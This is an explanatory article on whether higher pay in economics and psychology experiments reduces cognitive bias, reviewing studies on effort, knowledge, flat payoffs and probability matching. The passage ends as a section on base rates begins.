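# Does higher pay reduce irrational behaviour and cognitive bias in experiments?

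## What counts as higher stakes, and what counts as irrational?

Experiments on judgement and choice have found many ways in which people depart from economic theory's standard of rationality. Much of this work goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who in the 1970s documented a series of cognitive biases, or errors in judgement that go in a predictable direction. Participants often earn nothing, or a few dollars, for their answers. Economists who doubt that the findings apply to wages, savings or business can therefore argue that people would take more care, and stop making these errors, if enough money depended on the answer. Experimenters can test this by giving different groups the same problem and varying how much each group can earn.

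Researchers still quote the wording that Thaler (1986) gave the reply in *The Psychology and Economics Conference Handbook*: "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right." Thaler, an economist, was listing the ways other economists dismissed experimental findings, and he remarked that this one was an empirical question. Thirty years later, in *Behavioral Economics*, a presidential address to the American Economic Association, Thaler (2016) recalled that colleagues had mostly made such arguments in workshops and seldom in print. He judged that there was little or no evidence for this one.

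One version did reach print, in a foreword to a 1990 book by Robert Aumann, a leading figure in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Aumann objected to researchers who used experiments to argue that real people do not behave as game theory prescribes. He wrote that their subjects had little motivation, did not understand what they were doing and were "paid off by pittances". Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, a review of 74 studies, took the passage to imply that game theory would describe better-paid subjects, and replied that no laboratory evidence supported this and plenty contradicted it. Aumann's complaint also combines low motivation with misunderstanding, and higher pay may not fix both. It can help someone who misunderstands a task through inattention, but it does much less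 for someone who was attentive and is confidently mistaken.

People who know the field still commonly expect pay to help. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues asked 68 forecasters (45 researchers and 23 Harvard students) how money would change performance on well-known reasoning problems. On average, they predicted a 25 per cent improvement from ordinary laboratory pay, and a further 25 per cent from pay a hundred times higher.

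### Measuring the stakes

The stakes of an experiment are the amount by which a participant's payment depends on what he or she does in it. A generous fee for turning up does not raise them. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Incentives*, use the technical term "salient" for a payment that varies with the participant's actions. Camerer and Hogarth describe a memory experiment in which one group received $2 however well they remembered, so they had nothing at stake. The other group earned 10 cents for each correct item, with a $5 bonus for each of the five best performers. A hypothetical choice also has zero stakes, even if it is about winning or losing $1,000, because nobody will pay that sum.

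Arguments about stakes often confuse the effect of introducing performance pay with the effect of raising it substantially, and an experiment on one does not settle the other. Experimental economists are concerned with the first effect when they fault psychologists for frequently using hypothetical questions. Economists who do not run experiments are concerned with the second when they fault experimental economists for offering bonuses worth perhaps a couple of hours' wages.

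Camerer and Hogarth sorted the payments in each study into zero, low and high, and found that a disproportionate share of the changes in average behaviour came with the move from zero to low. Going from low to high more often made no difference. One plausible reason is that the first step can make a hypothetical choice real. In one experiment in the review, 31 per cent of participants said they would buy an everyday product such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9 per cent bought when the purchase was real. Saying yes to a hypothetical purchase costs nothing and may please the experimenter. When the purchase is real, people have to weigh pleasing the experimenter against spending money, so their behaviour can change even if they aren't thinking more clearly.

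"Low" and "high" in such reviews rank the payments within a single study, so the low payment in one experiment may exceed the high payment in another. The same sum is also worth more where incomes are lower, which is why Enke and colleagues ran their experiment in Nairobi, with 1,236 university students. Everyone received 450 Kenyan shillings for attending. Some could earn a bonus of 130 shillings (about $1.30) for a correct answer, and others could earn 13,000 shillings (about $130). The larger bonus was more than the median student's reported monthly income of 12,000 shillings and monthly spending of 10,000. The experimenters drew one of two questions at random for payment, so with the larger bonus, each correct answer had an expected value of 6,500 shillings, more than half the median monthly income.

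For American readers, the study gives equivalents of $23.50 and $2,350. These are about 18 times the dollar bonuses, and output per person is also about 18 times as high in the United States as in Kenya. The equivalents are best read as showing the size of the bonuses relative to average income, since $130 would not have bought $2,350 worth of goods in Nairobi.

The two comparisons also differ in quality within the Nairobi experiment. Every student first answered questions on one topic for the flat payment, and only then learned that they could earn a bonus for questions on another. The experimenters assigned the size of that bonus at random, so a difference between the 130-shilling and 13,000-shilling groups is good evidence about the effect of bonus size. But a difference between answers with and without a bonus could partly reflect practice or tiredness, as the experimenters acknowledge.

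### Averages and spread

Higher pay may change the average answer, or it may change how widely answers scatter around the average. The difference matters because random error, which has no consistent direction, tends to cancel out over many people, whereas bias does not. For example, guesses of a quantity might centre on 60 when the true value is 40. If higher pay makes the guesses cluster more tightly around 60, participants have become more careful, but their average guess is still 20 too high.

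Higher pay has repeatedly reduced the spread of results while barely changing the average. Camerer and Hogarth's review discusses two examples. Fiorina and Plott (1978) had five-person committees choose a point on a two-dimensional map of policies. Each member had a favourite point and earned more the closer the committee's choice came to it. The rate was 1 to 5 cents per unit of distance in one condition and $1 to $3 in the other. The higher pay hardly changed the average distance between the committees' choices and the point that game theory predicts, but it greatly reduced the variance around that point. Irwin and colleagues asked people to state what something was worth to them. Higher incentives halved the standard deviation of the valuations but didn't change the average.

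Careless errors are harder to separate from deliberate choices when the benchmark is at one end of the scale. If theory predicts that people will give away nothing, careless participants can err only by giving too much, so removing careless answers also lowers the average. A lower average is then weak evidence that anyone has changed their mind about how much to give.

### Right answers, consistent choices and equilibrium

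To call behaviour irrational, a researcher needs a rational benchmark, meaning the answer or pattern of choices that a stated theory of rationality requires. The experiments on stakes use three kinds of benchmark, each with a different standard for what counts as right.

The simplest standard is a correct answer. Suppose a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 shillings. Many people say 10, but then the bat would cost 110 and the pair 120. This problem comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a set of short questions, each with a tempting wrong answer that a little checking can expose. The correct answers don't depend on anyone's tastes, so if people get more of them right when they are paid more, their performance has improved.

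Choices between gambles usually have no correct answer, since one person may reasonably be more cautious than another. Researchers can still check whether a person's choices are consistent. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used two bets, one with a 35 in 36 chance of winning $10 and the other with an 11 in 36 chance of winning $30. The average payouts are close, at about $9.72 and $9.17, and either preference is defensible. But most people who chose the safer bet also set a higher minimum selling price on the riskier one.

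Suppose someone honestly prices the safer bet at $9 and the riskier bet at $12, but picks the safer one when choosing between them. To that person, the riskier bet is as good as $12 and the safer bet is as good as $9. Since $12 is better than $9, they should have picked the riskier bet. Researchers call this inconsistency a preference reversal. It violates the benchmark, but the benchmark doesn't show whether the prices or the choice is wrong.

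For games, the usual benchmark is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Two games recur in this literature. In the Ultimatum Game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money with another, who can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. In the Dictator Game, one person decides the split and the other has no say.

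Suppose the players of an Ultimatum Game have $10 to divide and care only about their own money. A responder offered one cent accepts it, because the alternative is nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers one cent, or whatever the smallest unit is. Strictly, this prediction requires more than equilibrium, because almost any division can be an equilibrium of the Ultimatum Game, as Cox and Sadiraj point out. If the responder's strategy is to refuse anything below $4, the proposer does best to offer $4, and the responder loses nothing by keeping that strategy because the threat never has to be carried out. Theorists rule out such cases by requiring each player's strategy to be the best one at every point the game could reach, including after an offer of one cent. They call an equilibrium that meets this requirement subgame-perfect. The Dictator Game doesn't need this requirement, because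 a dictator who cares only about their own money keeps it all.

The phrase "who care only about their own money" is an assumption about what people want, while the rest of the benchmark is an assumption about how well they reason. Someone who gives a stranger $3 out of $10 violates the first assumption but perhaps not the second, because generous choices can be as consistent as selfish ones. A responder who turns down one cent may understand the game perfectly and prefer getting nothing to accepting an insult. Camerer and Hogarth make the same point about bargaining, where people may miss the equilibrium because they are not purely self-interested or because they cannot work it out. If behaviour moves towards the own-money prediction as the sums grow, people may be reasoning better, or they may be acting less fairly because fairness costs them more. Only better reasoning would support the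 claim that they "get it right".

### Why economists pay and psychologists often do not

Economists first insisted on performance pay because they needed to control what goods were worth to participants, not because they wanted to correct errors. A theory of markets predicts prices from buyers' values and sellers' costs, which an observer normally cannot see. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, set out a solution he called induced-value theory. The experimenter invents a commodity with no use of its own, and assigns each buyer a value for it and each seller a cost. A buyer with a value of $10 who buys a unit for $7 receives the difference, $3, in cash. A seller with a cost of $4 who sells at $7 also receives $3. In general, at a price *P*, a buyer with assigned value *V* earns *V* − *P*, and a seller with assigned cost *C* earns *P* − *C*.

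Because the experimenter created the market's supply and demand, they know both exactly and can measure how much of the possible gain from trade the participants achieve. The method works only if people prefer more money to less, if their earnings depend on what they do, and if those earnings are large enough to outweigh the bother of trading and any other motives. Smith accepted that imaginary profits sometimes work in simple tasks, but thought their influence was likely to be "weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs".

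Gneezy, in *Experimental methods*, traces the practice of paying participants to the psychologist Sidney Siegel, whose work influenced Smith. In 1959 Siegel and Goldstein reported that people predicted events more successfully when correct predictions earned them more. In a leading 1993 textbook, Davis and Holt called the absence of such payments a "fatal error". Camerer and Hogarth searched the *American Economic Review* from 1970 to 1997 and found no published experiment without performance pay.

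Induced value is a strong reason to pay participants in a market experiment, because without the payments there would be no supply or demand to study. This reason doesn't automatically apply to other tasks. In the bat-and-ball problem, the ball costs 5 shillings whether or not anyone earns a bonus for the correct answer. In a Dictator Game, the researcher usually wants to learn what participants already value, rather than assign them new values.

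Psychologists, by contrast, generally believe that volunteers try reasonably hard without a bonus, according to Camerer and Hogarth, and that extra effort may not help when a good answer depends on discovering a principle such as Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Experimental economists and cognitive psychologists met in February 1988 to explore joint research, but according to Svorenčík (2016), in *The Sidney Siegel Tradition*, their approaches to experimentation were too different to reconcile.

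Experiments in economics and psychology differ in more than pay. Hertwig and Ortmann (2001), in *Experimental practices in economics*, observe that economists tend to repeat a task many times, because they expect behaviour to reach equilibrium only with experience, whereas psychologists who study decisions often ask a question once and give no feedback. If participants make fewer errors in an economist's laboratory than in a psychologist's, pay may not be the reason. To isolate the effect of stakes, an experiment has to change the payment while keeping the task, the instructions and the amount of practice the same.

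## Why might more money improve decisions, and when would it not?

Economists who expect higher stakes to improve decisions usually reason that thinking hard is tiring or dull, so people stop before they reach the best answer, but will keep going for longer if mistakes cost them more. Smith and Walker (1993) modelled this idea in *Monetary Rewards and Decision Cost in Experimental Economics*.

In the model, mental effort, such as concentrating or calculating, reduces error. Smith (2000), in a summary for a later printing of the paper, defines error as the gap between a person's actual decision and the one they would make if deciding were no burden. The person keeps thinking until the tedium of a little more effort would outweigh the extra earnings.

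A simplified version of the model shows how higher pay reduces random errors. Suppose that missing the best decision by *x* loses the person λ*bx*² dollars, where *b* measures how steeply earnings fall on either side of the best decision and λ is a multiplier that the experimenter can raise. If the misses average out to zero, the expected loss is λ*b* times their variance, which effort reduces. Doubling λ doubles the money that the same effort saves, so the person thinks harder and their decisions vary less. Their average decision doesn't change, because it was already right.

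Smith and Walker surveyed 31 experiments and found that higher rewards reduced the variance around the predicted outcome in almost all of them, as the model implies. In several experiments, the average also moved towards the prediction of a rational model. The simplified version can't explain this shift because it assumes that errors cancel out, which would leave the average at the prediction even when rewards are low. Confusion about the task might account for some of these cases. Smith and Walker advised experimenters who found error "biased enough to contradict the theory" to suspect their own instructions and procedures first.

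People may also want something besides money. In probability-matching experiments, participants bet repeatedly on which of two lights will come on. If red comes on at random 60 per cent of the time, someone who always bets on red wins 60 per cent of the time. Many people bet on red roughly 60 per cent of the time, which wins 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Higher pay moves them towards always betting on red. Camerer and Hogarth, drawing on Smith and Walker, suggest that people get bored of making the same bet for hundreds of rounds and will put up with more boredom for more money. If so, higher pay changes average behaviour without improving anyone's reasoning. But Camerer and Hogarth also list probability matching among the tasks where closer attention improves performance, so the improvement may have more than one cause.

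### How much thinking a bonus buys

An illustration with invented numbers shows how quickly the returns to a bonus can run out. Someone will win a prize of *S* dollars if they answer a question correctly. Their chance of success is *p*₀ if they answer at once, and thinking can add at most *k* to it. Each minute of thought costs them *c* dollars' worth of tedium, and *a* sets how fast thinking pays off. They choose the number of minutes, *e*, that maximises

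*S*(*p*₀ + *k*(1 − exp(−*ae*))) − *ce*.

At any point, further thought adds to expected winnings at a rate of *Ska* exp(−*ae*) dollars a minute. This rate falls as the minutes pass, and the person should stop when it has dropped to *c*. That happens at

*e*\* = ln(*Ska*/*c*)/*a*.

Suppose thinking can add at most 10 percentage points (*k* = 0.10), *a* is 1, and a minute of thought costs 5 cents. A prize of 50 cents or less then buys no thought at all. Larger prizes have these effects:

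| Prize | Minutes of thought | Gain in chance of success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| $1.30 | 0.96 | 6.15 |
| $13 | 3.26 | 9.62 |
| $130 | 5.56 | 9.96 |

Raising pay from $1.30 to $130 makes the person think nearly six times as long but increases their chance of success by less than 4 percentage points, a smaller gain than the first $1.30 produced. This is one possible explanation for Camerer and Hogarth's finding that starting to pay people changes their behaviour more often than paying them more does.

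The result depends on the assumed values. Suppose instead that the problem takes long, slow work to solve, with *k* = 0.50 and *a* = 0.1. With the $1.30 prize, the person now thinks for 2.6 minutes and gains about 12 points. With the $130 prize, they think for almost 49 minutes and gain about 50 points. Very high stakes could therefore matter a great deal for a problem that takes most of an hour to solve, but they matter less for a short question where a minute's checking reveals whatever the person is able to see.

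Some people also think hard without being paid for it. Camerer and Hogarth note that people who enjoy mental effort are more likely than others to volunteer for experiments. In the formula, their *c* is close to zero, so they do most of the useful thinking without a bonus. Students who must take part for course credit, or shoppers recruited in a mall, may have more room to increase their effort.

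### Effort needs something to work with

In the illustration, *k* stands for how much thinking can help, which depends partly on the person's knowledge. Camerer and Hogarth built their framework around this point. They kept Smith and Walker's mental effort, which they call labour, and added cognitive capital (the knowledge, rules and skills a person brings to the task) and production (what the task requires for a good answer). Effort improves performance only if the person's capital suits the task.

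Capital can also replace effort. In Camerer and Hogarth's example, the stagecoach problem, a traveller has to find the cheapest route through a series of towns. Suppose the journey has five stops, with three possible towns at each, and every town has a direct road to each town at the next stop. A patient person could add up the cost of all 3⁵, or 243, complete routes. A person who knows dynamic programming could instead start at the destination, work out the cheapest way to finish from each town, and move back one stop at a time. This gives the same answer and uses each of the 42 road costs only once. A bonus may persuade the first person to check all 243 routes, but it is unlikely to make them invent dynamic programming during the task.

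Camerer and Hogarth think that people build up useful capital (knowledge and skill) over days or years, whereas an experiment typically lasts one to three hours. Paying people in the laboratory therefore changes their labour (mental effort) but leaves their capital almost fixed. They accept that incentives can have larger effects outside the laboratory, where people have time to take a class, practise or ask for advice.

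Smith and Walker treated mental effort as something they could detect only through its effects on decisions. Camerer and Hogarth replied that researchers can measure it more directly, and described two experiments that measured people's pupils, which dilate as they concentrate. Kahneman and Peavler (1969) had participants learn pairs of digits and nouns, and offered either 1 cent or 5 cents for recalling each noun. Pupils widened slightly more for the 5-cent nouns, and participants recalled 55 per cent of them, against 18 per cent of the 1-cent nouns. In a 1968 experiment by Kahneman, Peavler and Onuska, participants heard four digits and repeated them, adding 0 or 1 to each. Higher pay again widened their pupils, but accuracy didn't improve, since they already got 88 per cent right at the lower rate.

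Higher pay can also fail to improve decisions when the task is very hard. Samuelson and Bazerman (1985) found that real money did not improve bids in a problem about buying a company, which Camerer and Hogarth attributed to the best bid being extremely hard to find. So participants may have worked harder even when pay did not improve their accuracy.

In *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) used prompts rather than pay to change how people thought. They gave 1,706 people standard problems on biases such as the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Some were prompted to think fast and others to think slowly. The slow group did better, by about as much as people who score one point higher on the four-point CRT scale. Knowledge of the relevant rules explained further differences in performance,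 and Lawson and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from combining slower thinking with knowledge that suits the problem. People who know the conjunction rule can use extra time to check their answer against it, while those who don't may just apply a misleading impression more thoroughly.

If capital matters this much, other remedies should be able to match higher pay, and some do. Camerer and Hogarth cite Eger and Dickhaut (1982), who found that replacing the abstract labels in a probability problem with accounting terms helped accounting students about as much as higher incentives did. Smith and Walker estimated that practice in one previous session tightened auction bids around the theoretical prediction as much as a large increase in pay. Camerer and Hogarth give that increase as tenfold in one passage and twentyfold in another.

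### Does pay help people who know more?

The framework implies that a bonus should do more for people who have the right knowledge. Some evidence comes from the memory experiment mentioned earlier, in which Libby and Lipe (1992) asked auditing students to recall 28 accounting controls, such as keeping spoiled cheques on file. Students on performance pay worked about three minutes longer than those on a flat payment and recalled an average of 12.0 controls, compared with 9.8. When students had to recognise the controls on a new list, performance pay made little difference, with averages of 16.3 and 15.8. Libby and Lipe's explanation was that effort helps a great deal with recall but only slightly with recognition.

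Rydval (2005), in *Capital and Labor Effects in a Recall Task*, reanalysed the data from 117 of these students. He put students in the high-knowledge group if they had taken more accounting courses than the median student or had any experience of auditing work. He also separated the students who learned about the performance pay before memorising the list from those who learned about it only when they were about to recall it. The average numbers of controls recalled were:

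| Payment | Lower knowledge | Higher knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | 8.9 | 10.3 |
| Performance pay, announced before memorising | 11.1 | 13.2 |
| Performance pay, announced just before recall | 7.5 | 14.3 |

The high-knowledge students did significantly better under both kinds of performance pay than under the flat payment. Among the low-knowledge students, Rydval found no statistically significant difference between the three conditions. Across all conditions, the two knowledge groups differed by about three controls, slightly more than the largest average gain from performance pay.

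This fits the framework, but the evidence is weak. A significant gain in one group and an insignificant gain in the other do not show that the gains differ, and when Rydval tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Each low-knowledge cell had only 15 or 16 students. Among students who heard about the pay before memorising, the gains were similar, at 2.2 controls for the low-knowledge group and 2.9 for the high-knowledge group. Most of the apparent interaction comes from the students who heard only afterwards. Libby and Lipe suggested that these students had to search for faint memories, and that accounting knowledge helped them succeed. That is plausible, but knowledge was not randomly assigned, and students with more of it may also have had better memories or more interest in the subject.

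An experiment by Awasthi and Pratt (1990), which Camerer and Hogarth review, supports the same conclusion. Participants took 5.7 minutes on average when paid $2.42 (in 1997 dollars) for each judgement problem they answered correctly, compared with 4.2 minutes without the bonus, but the proportion making errors fell only from 46 to 41 per cent. It fell from 44 to 21 per cent among people who scored highly on a test of perceptual ability, while the others did not improve.

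### More consistent, and more consistently wrong

Missing knowledge can leave a person guessing, or it can leave them confident in a wrong answer, and higher stakes affect the two differently. Economists often model noisy choice with the logit rule. For a choice between a correct and an incorrect option, one version is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−*Sd*)),

where *S* is the size of the stakes relative to some starting level, and *d* is the advantage that the person perceives in the correct option at that level. The rule follows if the person compares the options with some random disturbance, such as a lapse of attention or a passing whim, and picks whichever looks better at that moment. As *S* rises, the perceived advantage outweighs the disturbance more often.

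Someone who leans towards the correct option, with *d* = 0.5, chooses it 62 per cent of the time at the starting stakes (*S* = 1) and 99 per cent of the time when the stakes are ten times higher. Someone who has misunderstood the problem and leans equally far the other way, with *d* = −0.5, chooses correctly only by accident. This happens 38 per cent of the time at the starting stakes and less than 1 per cent of the time at tenfold stakes.

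In this example, money removes random error, so people who hold the misconception answer wrongly more often. A group split evenly between the two kinds of people would score 50 per cent at both low and high stakes. An experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that money had no effect, although every participant had become far more consistent.

The example holds *d* fixed, so it leaves out any extra thinking that might expose the misconception. If higher stakes led the second person to check their reasoning and find the mistake, *d* would turn positive and the same stakes would then help them. Smith and Walker's model describes this extra checking, but in Camerer and Hogarth's framework it works only if the person has a rule to check against.

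The logit example also assumes that noise does not grow with the stakes. A more general version divides *Sd* by a noise level μ, which the example sets at 1. If tenfold stakes also raise μ tenfold, the two changes cancel and the first person still chooses correctly 62 per cent of the time. This could happen if people judge sums in proportion, so that $20 against $10 feels much like $2 against $1, or if large sums make them nervous. In *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999) tested a logit model of games in which two players each have two options. They found little support for its prediction that behaviour would change with the size of the payoffs, though a version that allowed for differences between people fitted significantly better. The fixed-noise assumption therefore needs testing in each setting.

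### Mistakes that cost pennies

Even when an experiment pays well overall, participants may lose very little money by making the mistake it studies. The economist Glenn Harrison raised this objection to auction research in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* (1989). In a first-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Experimenters had found that people bid more than theory predicts for bidders who care only about their expected earnings. Harrison proposed measuring departures from the theory by how much money bidders could expect to lose from them, and judged that the evidence was then too weak to reject the theory.

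For example, suppose four bidders each have a private value for the object, drawn at random between $0 and $10. In equilibrium, such bidders offer three-quarters of their value. A bidder with a value of $8 should therefore bid $6, which wins 51 per cent of the time and earns 102.4 cents on average. If they bid $6.50 while the others keep to the rule, they win more often but make less each time they win, and their average earnings fall to 97.6 cents, so a 50-cent mistake costs them less than 5 cents. Economists call this a flat payoff, because earnings barely change over a wide range of decisions near the best one.

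In *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists*, Harrison (1994) extended the objection to choices between gambles. He argued that an experiment tests a theory properly only if the reward for the choice the theory predicts exceeds the reward for the alternative by more than δ, the subjective cost of getting the choice right. Nobody can observe δ directly, so Harrison wanted experimenters to report the range of δ values for which their design would meet this condition.

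Preference reversals were one of his main cases. In the standard experiment, people name the lowest price at which they would sell a bet, and the experimenter draws a buying offer at random between nothing and $9.99. If the offer is higher than the named price, they receive the offer. Otherwise they play the bet. Someone who overprices a bet by $1 loses out only if the offer lands in that $1 gap. The chance of that is about one in ten and the average loss is 50 cents, so the expected cost of the mistake is 5 cents. Since only one of 18 decisions counted for payment, the expected cost was really less than a third of a cent. Harrison repeated the experiment with 14 students and observed reversals 45 per cent of the time, at an average cost of 0.6 cents each.

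He then changed the bets so that the two in each pair differed in expected value by $1. With 25 students, the reversal rate fell to 10 per cent. The fall was large, though the samples were small. But the students may not have become more rational. Suppose somebody always overprices risky bets by 60 cents. If the two bets are worth the same to them, this error is enough to put their prices in the wrong order. If the safer bet is worth $1 more to them, they will price it higher even though they still overprice the risky one by 60 cents, so the reversal disappears without any change in the bias.

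Cox, Smith and Walker (1992) defended the auction research in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, a comment with the same title as Harrison's article. They noted that, under standard theory, people maximise their earnings "however flat is the payoff hill". If a small loss is not worth avoiding, people must care about something besides the money, such as effort. Flat payoffs can then explain why a theory that leaves out effort fails, but that theory has still failed. Smith and Walker built the same idea into their own model. In the simplified version above, a small *b* has exactly the same effect as a small λ.

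Cox and colleagues also disputed the measurement. Harrison had reported the median loss, but only the highest bid wins an auction, so a middling bid has little chance of winning whether or not it is the right one. They quoted Daniel Friedman's observation that, by this method, even random bidding by four or more people between zero and their own values would look statistically negligible. In one series of their own experiments, theoretical profits averaged $48.42 and participants made $22.48, a shortfall of over $25. That is far more than pennies, but it compares participants' profits with what they would have made if everyone had bid lower. One person who lowered only their own bids would have gained much less, and motivation depends on that individual gain.

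Smith and Walker (1993) gave a more direct reply in *Rewards, Experience and Decision Costs in First Price Auctions* by multiplying payoffs by up to 20. Bids became less scattered but did not come down towards the prediction, so low stakes had contributed to the scatter but could not explain the overbidding. Flat payoffs also do not easily explain why bids were consistently too high, since careless people should err in both directions if bidding a little too high costs about the same as bidding a little too low.

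### Telling the explanations apart

All of these accounts allow higher pay to increase effort, so finding that better-paid people take longer does not show which one is right. If too little effort was the problem, accuracy should rise with the time people spend, and very large bonuses should help most on problems that reward long work. If people lack the capital, those who are paid more should take longer but make the same mistakes, and teaching them the missing rule should help even at low pay. Camerer and colleagues tested the effect of teaching in 1993, using bargaining problems that require people to reason backwards from the final round. Participants who were taught the method behaved differently from those who were not, which suggests that the untaught participants had lacked the method and could have learned it easily.

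A researcher needs to ask each person several similar questions to detect an entrenched misconception. Someone who gets half of them right at low stakes and none at high stakes is applying a wrong rule more consistently when the stakes are high. Asking a hundred people one question each cannot show this, because some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses.

The flat-payoff objection predicts instead that increasing the cost of the particular mistake will be enough to improve decisions, even if average earnings stay the same. The objection is also much weaker against experiments that pay a large all-or-nothing bonus for a correct answer, such as the $130 that Enke and colleagues offered some students in Nairobi.

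## What do ordinary laboratory payments do to judgement errors?

Most experiments on stakes have offered a few cents or a few dollars for a good answer, so researchers know far more about payments of this size than about large ones. Camerer and Hogarth's review is still the usual starting point. They collected the studies they already knew of and every article from 1990 to 1998 in four leading economics journals that varied financial incentives. They included only studies that compared substantially different levels of pay and reported results in enough detail to classify the effect.

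They then sorted the results by whether higher pay improved average performance, made it worse or left it unchanged. A fourth group held studies in which pay changed behaviour but nobody could call the change better or worse, such as a greater reluctance to take risky bets. Adding up their counts gives these totals:

| Type of task | Pay helped | No effect on the average | Pay hurt | Behaviour changed, but no standard |
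|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements and decisions | 15 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Games and markets | 7 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Individual choices, such as gambles | 1 | 7 | 1 | 13 |
| All | 23 | 27 | 9 | 15 |

Camerer and Hogarth's first conclusion was that pay most often had no effect on average performance. But the results differed greatly by type of task. Pay improved performance in 15 of the 28 judgement studies, while most of the studies that found no effect were of games and markets. Judgement tasks also made up eight of the nine cases in which pay worsened performance.

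Six of the 15 successes involved memory or clerical work, such as copying data from questionnaires onto forms, so they are not evidence about cognitive bias. Among the memory studies, three found that pay helped, three found no effect and one found that it hurt. In one of the studies that found no effect, Craik and Tulving (1975) offered three rates of pay, the highest six times the lowest, and participants remembered 65, 64 and 66 per cent of the words. In another, by Nilsson (1987), people competing for a prize said they had worked harder but recalled no more than the others.

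Camerer and Hogarth suspect that when pay makes results less scattered, it does so mostly by removing extreme answers from people who were not trying. But real money sometimes makes results more scattered, as it did with the bids in Samuelson and Bazerman's problem about buying a company.

### What the count can support

Camerer and Hogarth's best-known conclusion, which they offered as a provocative conjecture, is that no replicated study had rejected a theory of rational choice at low stakes, in favour of a well-specified psychological alternative, and then accepted the theory at high stakes. The conjecture is about errors disappearing, so a study in which pay halved the error rate would not contradict it. It counts against the view that people "will get it right" if the stakes are large enough, but is compatible with the weaker view that they will get it right more often.

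The review also has limits, most of which Camerer and Hogarth pointed out themselves. They did not sample studies at random, and they invited readers to treat the paper as "an informed essay or collection of conjectures". Sorting the studies took some judgement. They listed an experiment by Harrison on choices between gambles as one where pay helped, although the improvement had a *p*-value of 0.14, which is weak evidence by the usual standard of 0.05. They listed Fiorina and Plott's committee experiment under "no effect", although the average outcome's distance from the predicted point fell from 2.5 units to 1, with *p*-values of 0.08 and 0.11 on the two dimensions of the map.

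Counting studies also tends to hide small effects. Suppose pay raises the proportion of people who answer a question correctly from 45 to 55 per cent. An experiment with 50 people in each group would have only about a 17 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference, so about five out of six such experiments would be counted as finding no effect. Pooling the data from 20 of them would almost certainly produce a significant result. Camerer and Hogarth acknowledged that a meta-analysis, which combines the sizes of the effects, could find a benefit that their method missed.

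Jenkins and colleagues published a meta-analysis of how pay affects performance in 1998, mostly covering tasks that resemble routine work. Camerer and Hogarth report that it included 47 studies from applied psychology journals. Of these, 41 measured how much people produced, for example when assembling toy construction kits or coding items, and most found that pay increased output significantly. Only six measured the quality of the work, and the effects were weak.

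Six studies are too few to settle much, but the distinction between quantity and quality is important because cognitive biases are faults of quality. Someone who applies a wrong rule to twice as many problems in an hour has worked harder without becoming less biased. Another review, by Bonner, Young and Hastie (1996), found a similar pattern. Pay frequently helped with enduring pain, spotting typing errors and clerical work. The evidence was weaker for memory and judgement, and pay had essentially no benefit in problem-solving.

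### Betting on the likelier light

Small payments have their clearest effect on probability matching. As the previous section showed, when a red light comes on 60 per cent of the time, people who bet on red 60 per cent of the time win only 52 per cent of their bets. Their bets have the same mix of colours as the lights, but that would help only if the bets on red fell in the rounds when red came on, and nobody can arrange that.

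More generally, if the likelier light comes on with probability *p* and someone bets on it a fraction *q* of the time, their chance of winning is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*q*.

When *p* is more than a half, the chance of winning rises with *q*, so the best policy is to bet on the likelier light every time. Matching falls furthest short of this policy when *p* is 75 per cent. A matcher then wins 62.5 per cent of the time, 12.5 percentage points less than someone who always bets on the likelier light.

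Siegel, Siegel and Andrews (1964) asked three groups to predict which of two lights would come on. The first group earned nothing for correct predictions, the second earned 23 cents for each, and the third also lost 23 cents for each wrong one (amounts in 1997 money, as reported by Camerer and Hogarth). The groups bet on the likelier light 70, 77 and 93 per cent of the time, respectively. The third group came close to the best policy, which is to bet on that light every time, but it isn't clear whether this was because people especially dislike losses or because the penalty doubled the difference in pay between a right and a wrong prediction.

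Castellan (1969) found a much smaller effect when he raised the payment tenfold, from about 4 cents to 40 cents a round. When one light came on 77.5 per cent of the time, the share of bets placed on it rose from 83 to 87 per cent. By the formula above, this would increase people's winning rate from 68.2 to 70.4 per cent, whereas always betting on that light would win 77.5 per cent of the time. With a 60 per cent light, the share rose from 58 to 61 per cent, which would increase the winning rate by about half a percentage point.

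Higher pay seems to work better alongside practice and feedback. In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy gave participants large financial incentives, regular feedback and extensive training. A large proportion of participants in each of the three experiments adopted the best policy, and all three factors contributed. Many people can therefore learn to stop probability matching, but these experiments don't show that money alone would be enough.

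People may match because the better strategy, always betting on the likelier option, hasn't occurred to them. In *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016), where choices had real money at stake, many matchers rated that strategy as better once someone had described it to them. This counts against boredom as a complete explanation, because the boredom account that Camerer and Hogarth took from Smith and Walker implies that matchers already know the better strategy and find it too dull to follow. People also matched when there was no pattern they could find or exploit, which counts against the mere search for a pattern in the lights as a complete explanation. Matchers scored lower on the CRT than people who always chose the likelier option. If the better strategy hasn't come to mind, a bonus can help only by making people think about the task for longer, whereas a one-sentence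 description can help at once.

### Base rates

A base rate is how common something is before any specific evidence comes in. People often give it too little weight when they judge probabilities and rely instead on how closely the evidence resembles each possibility.

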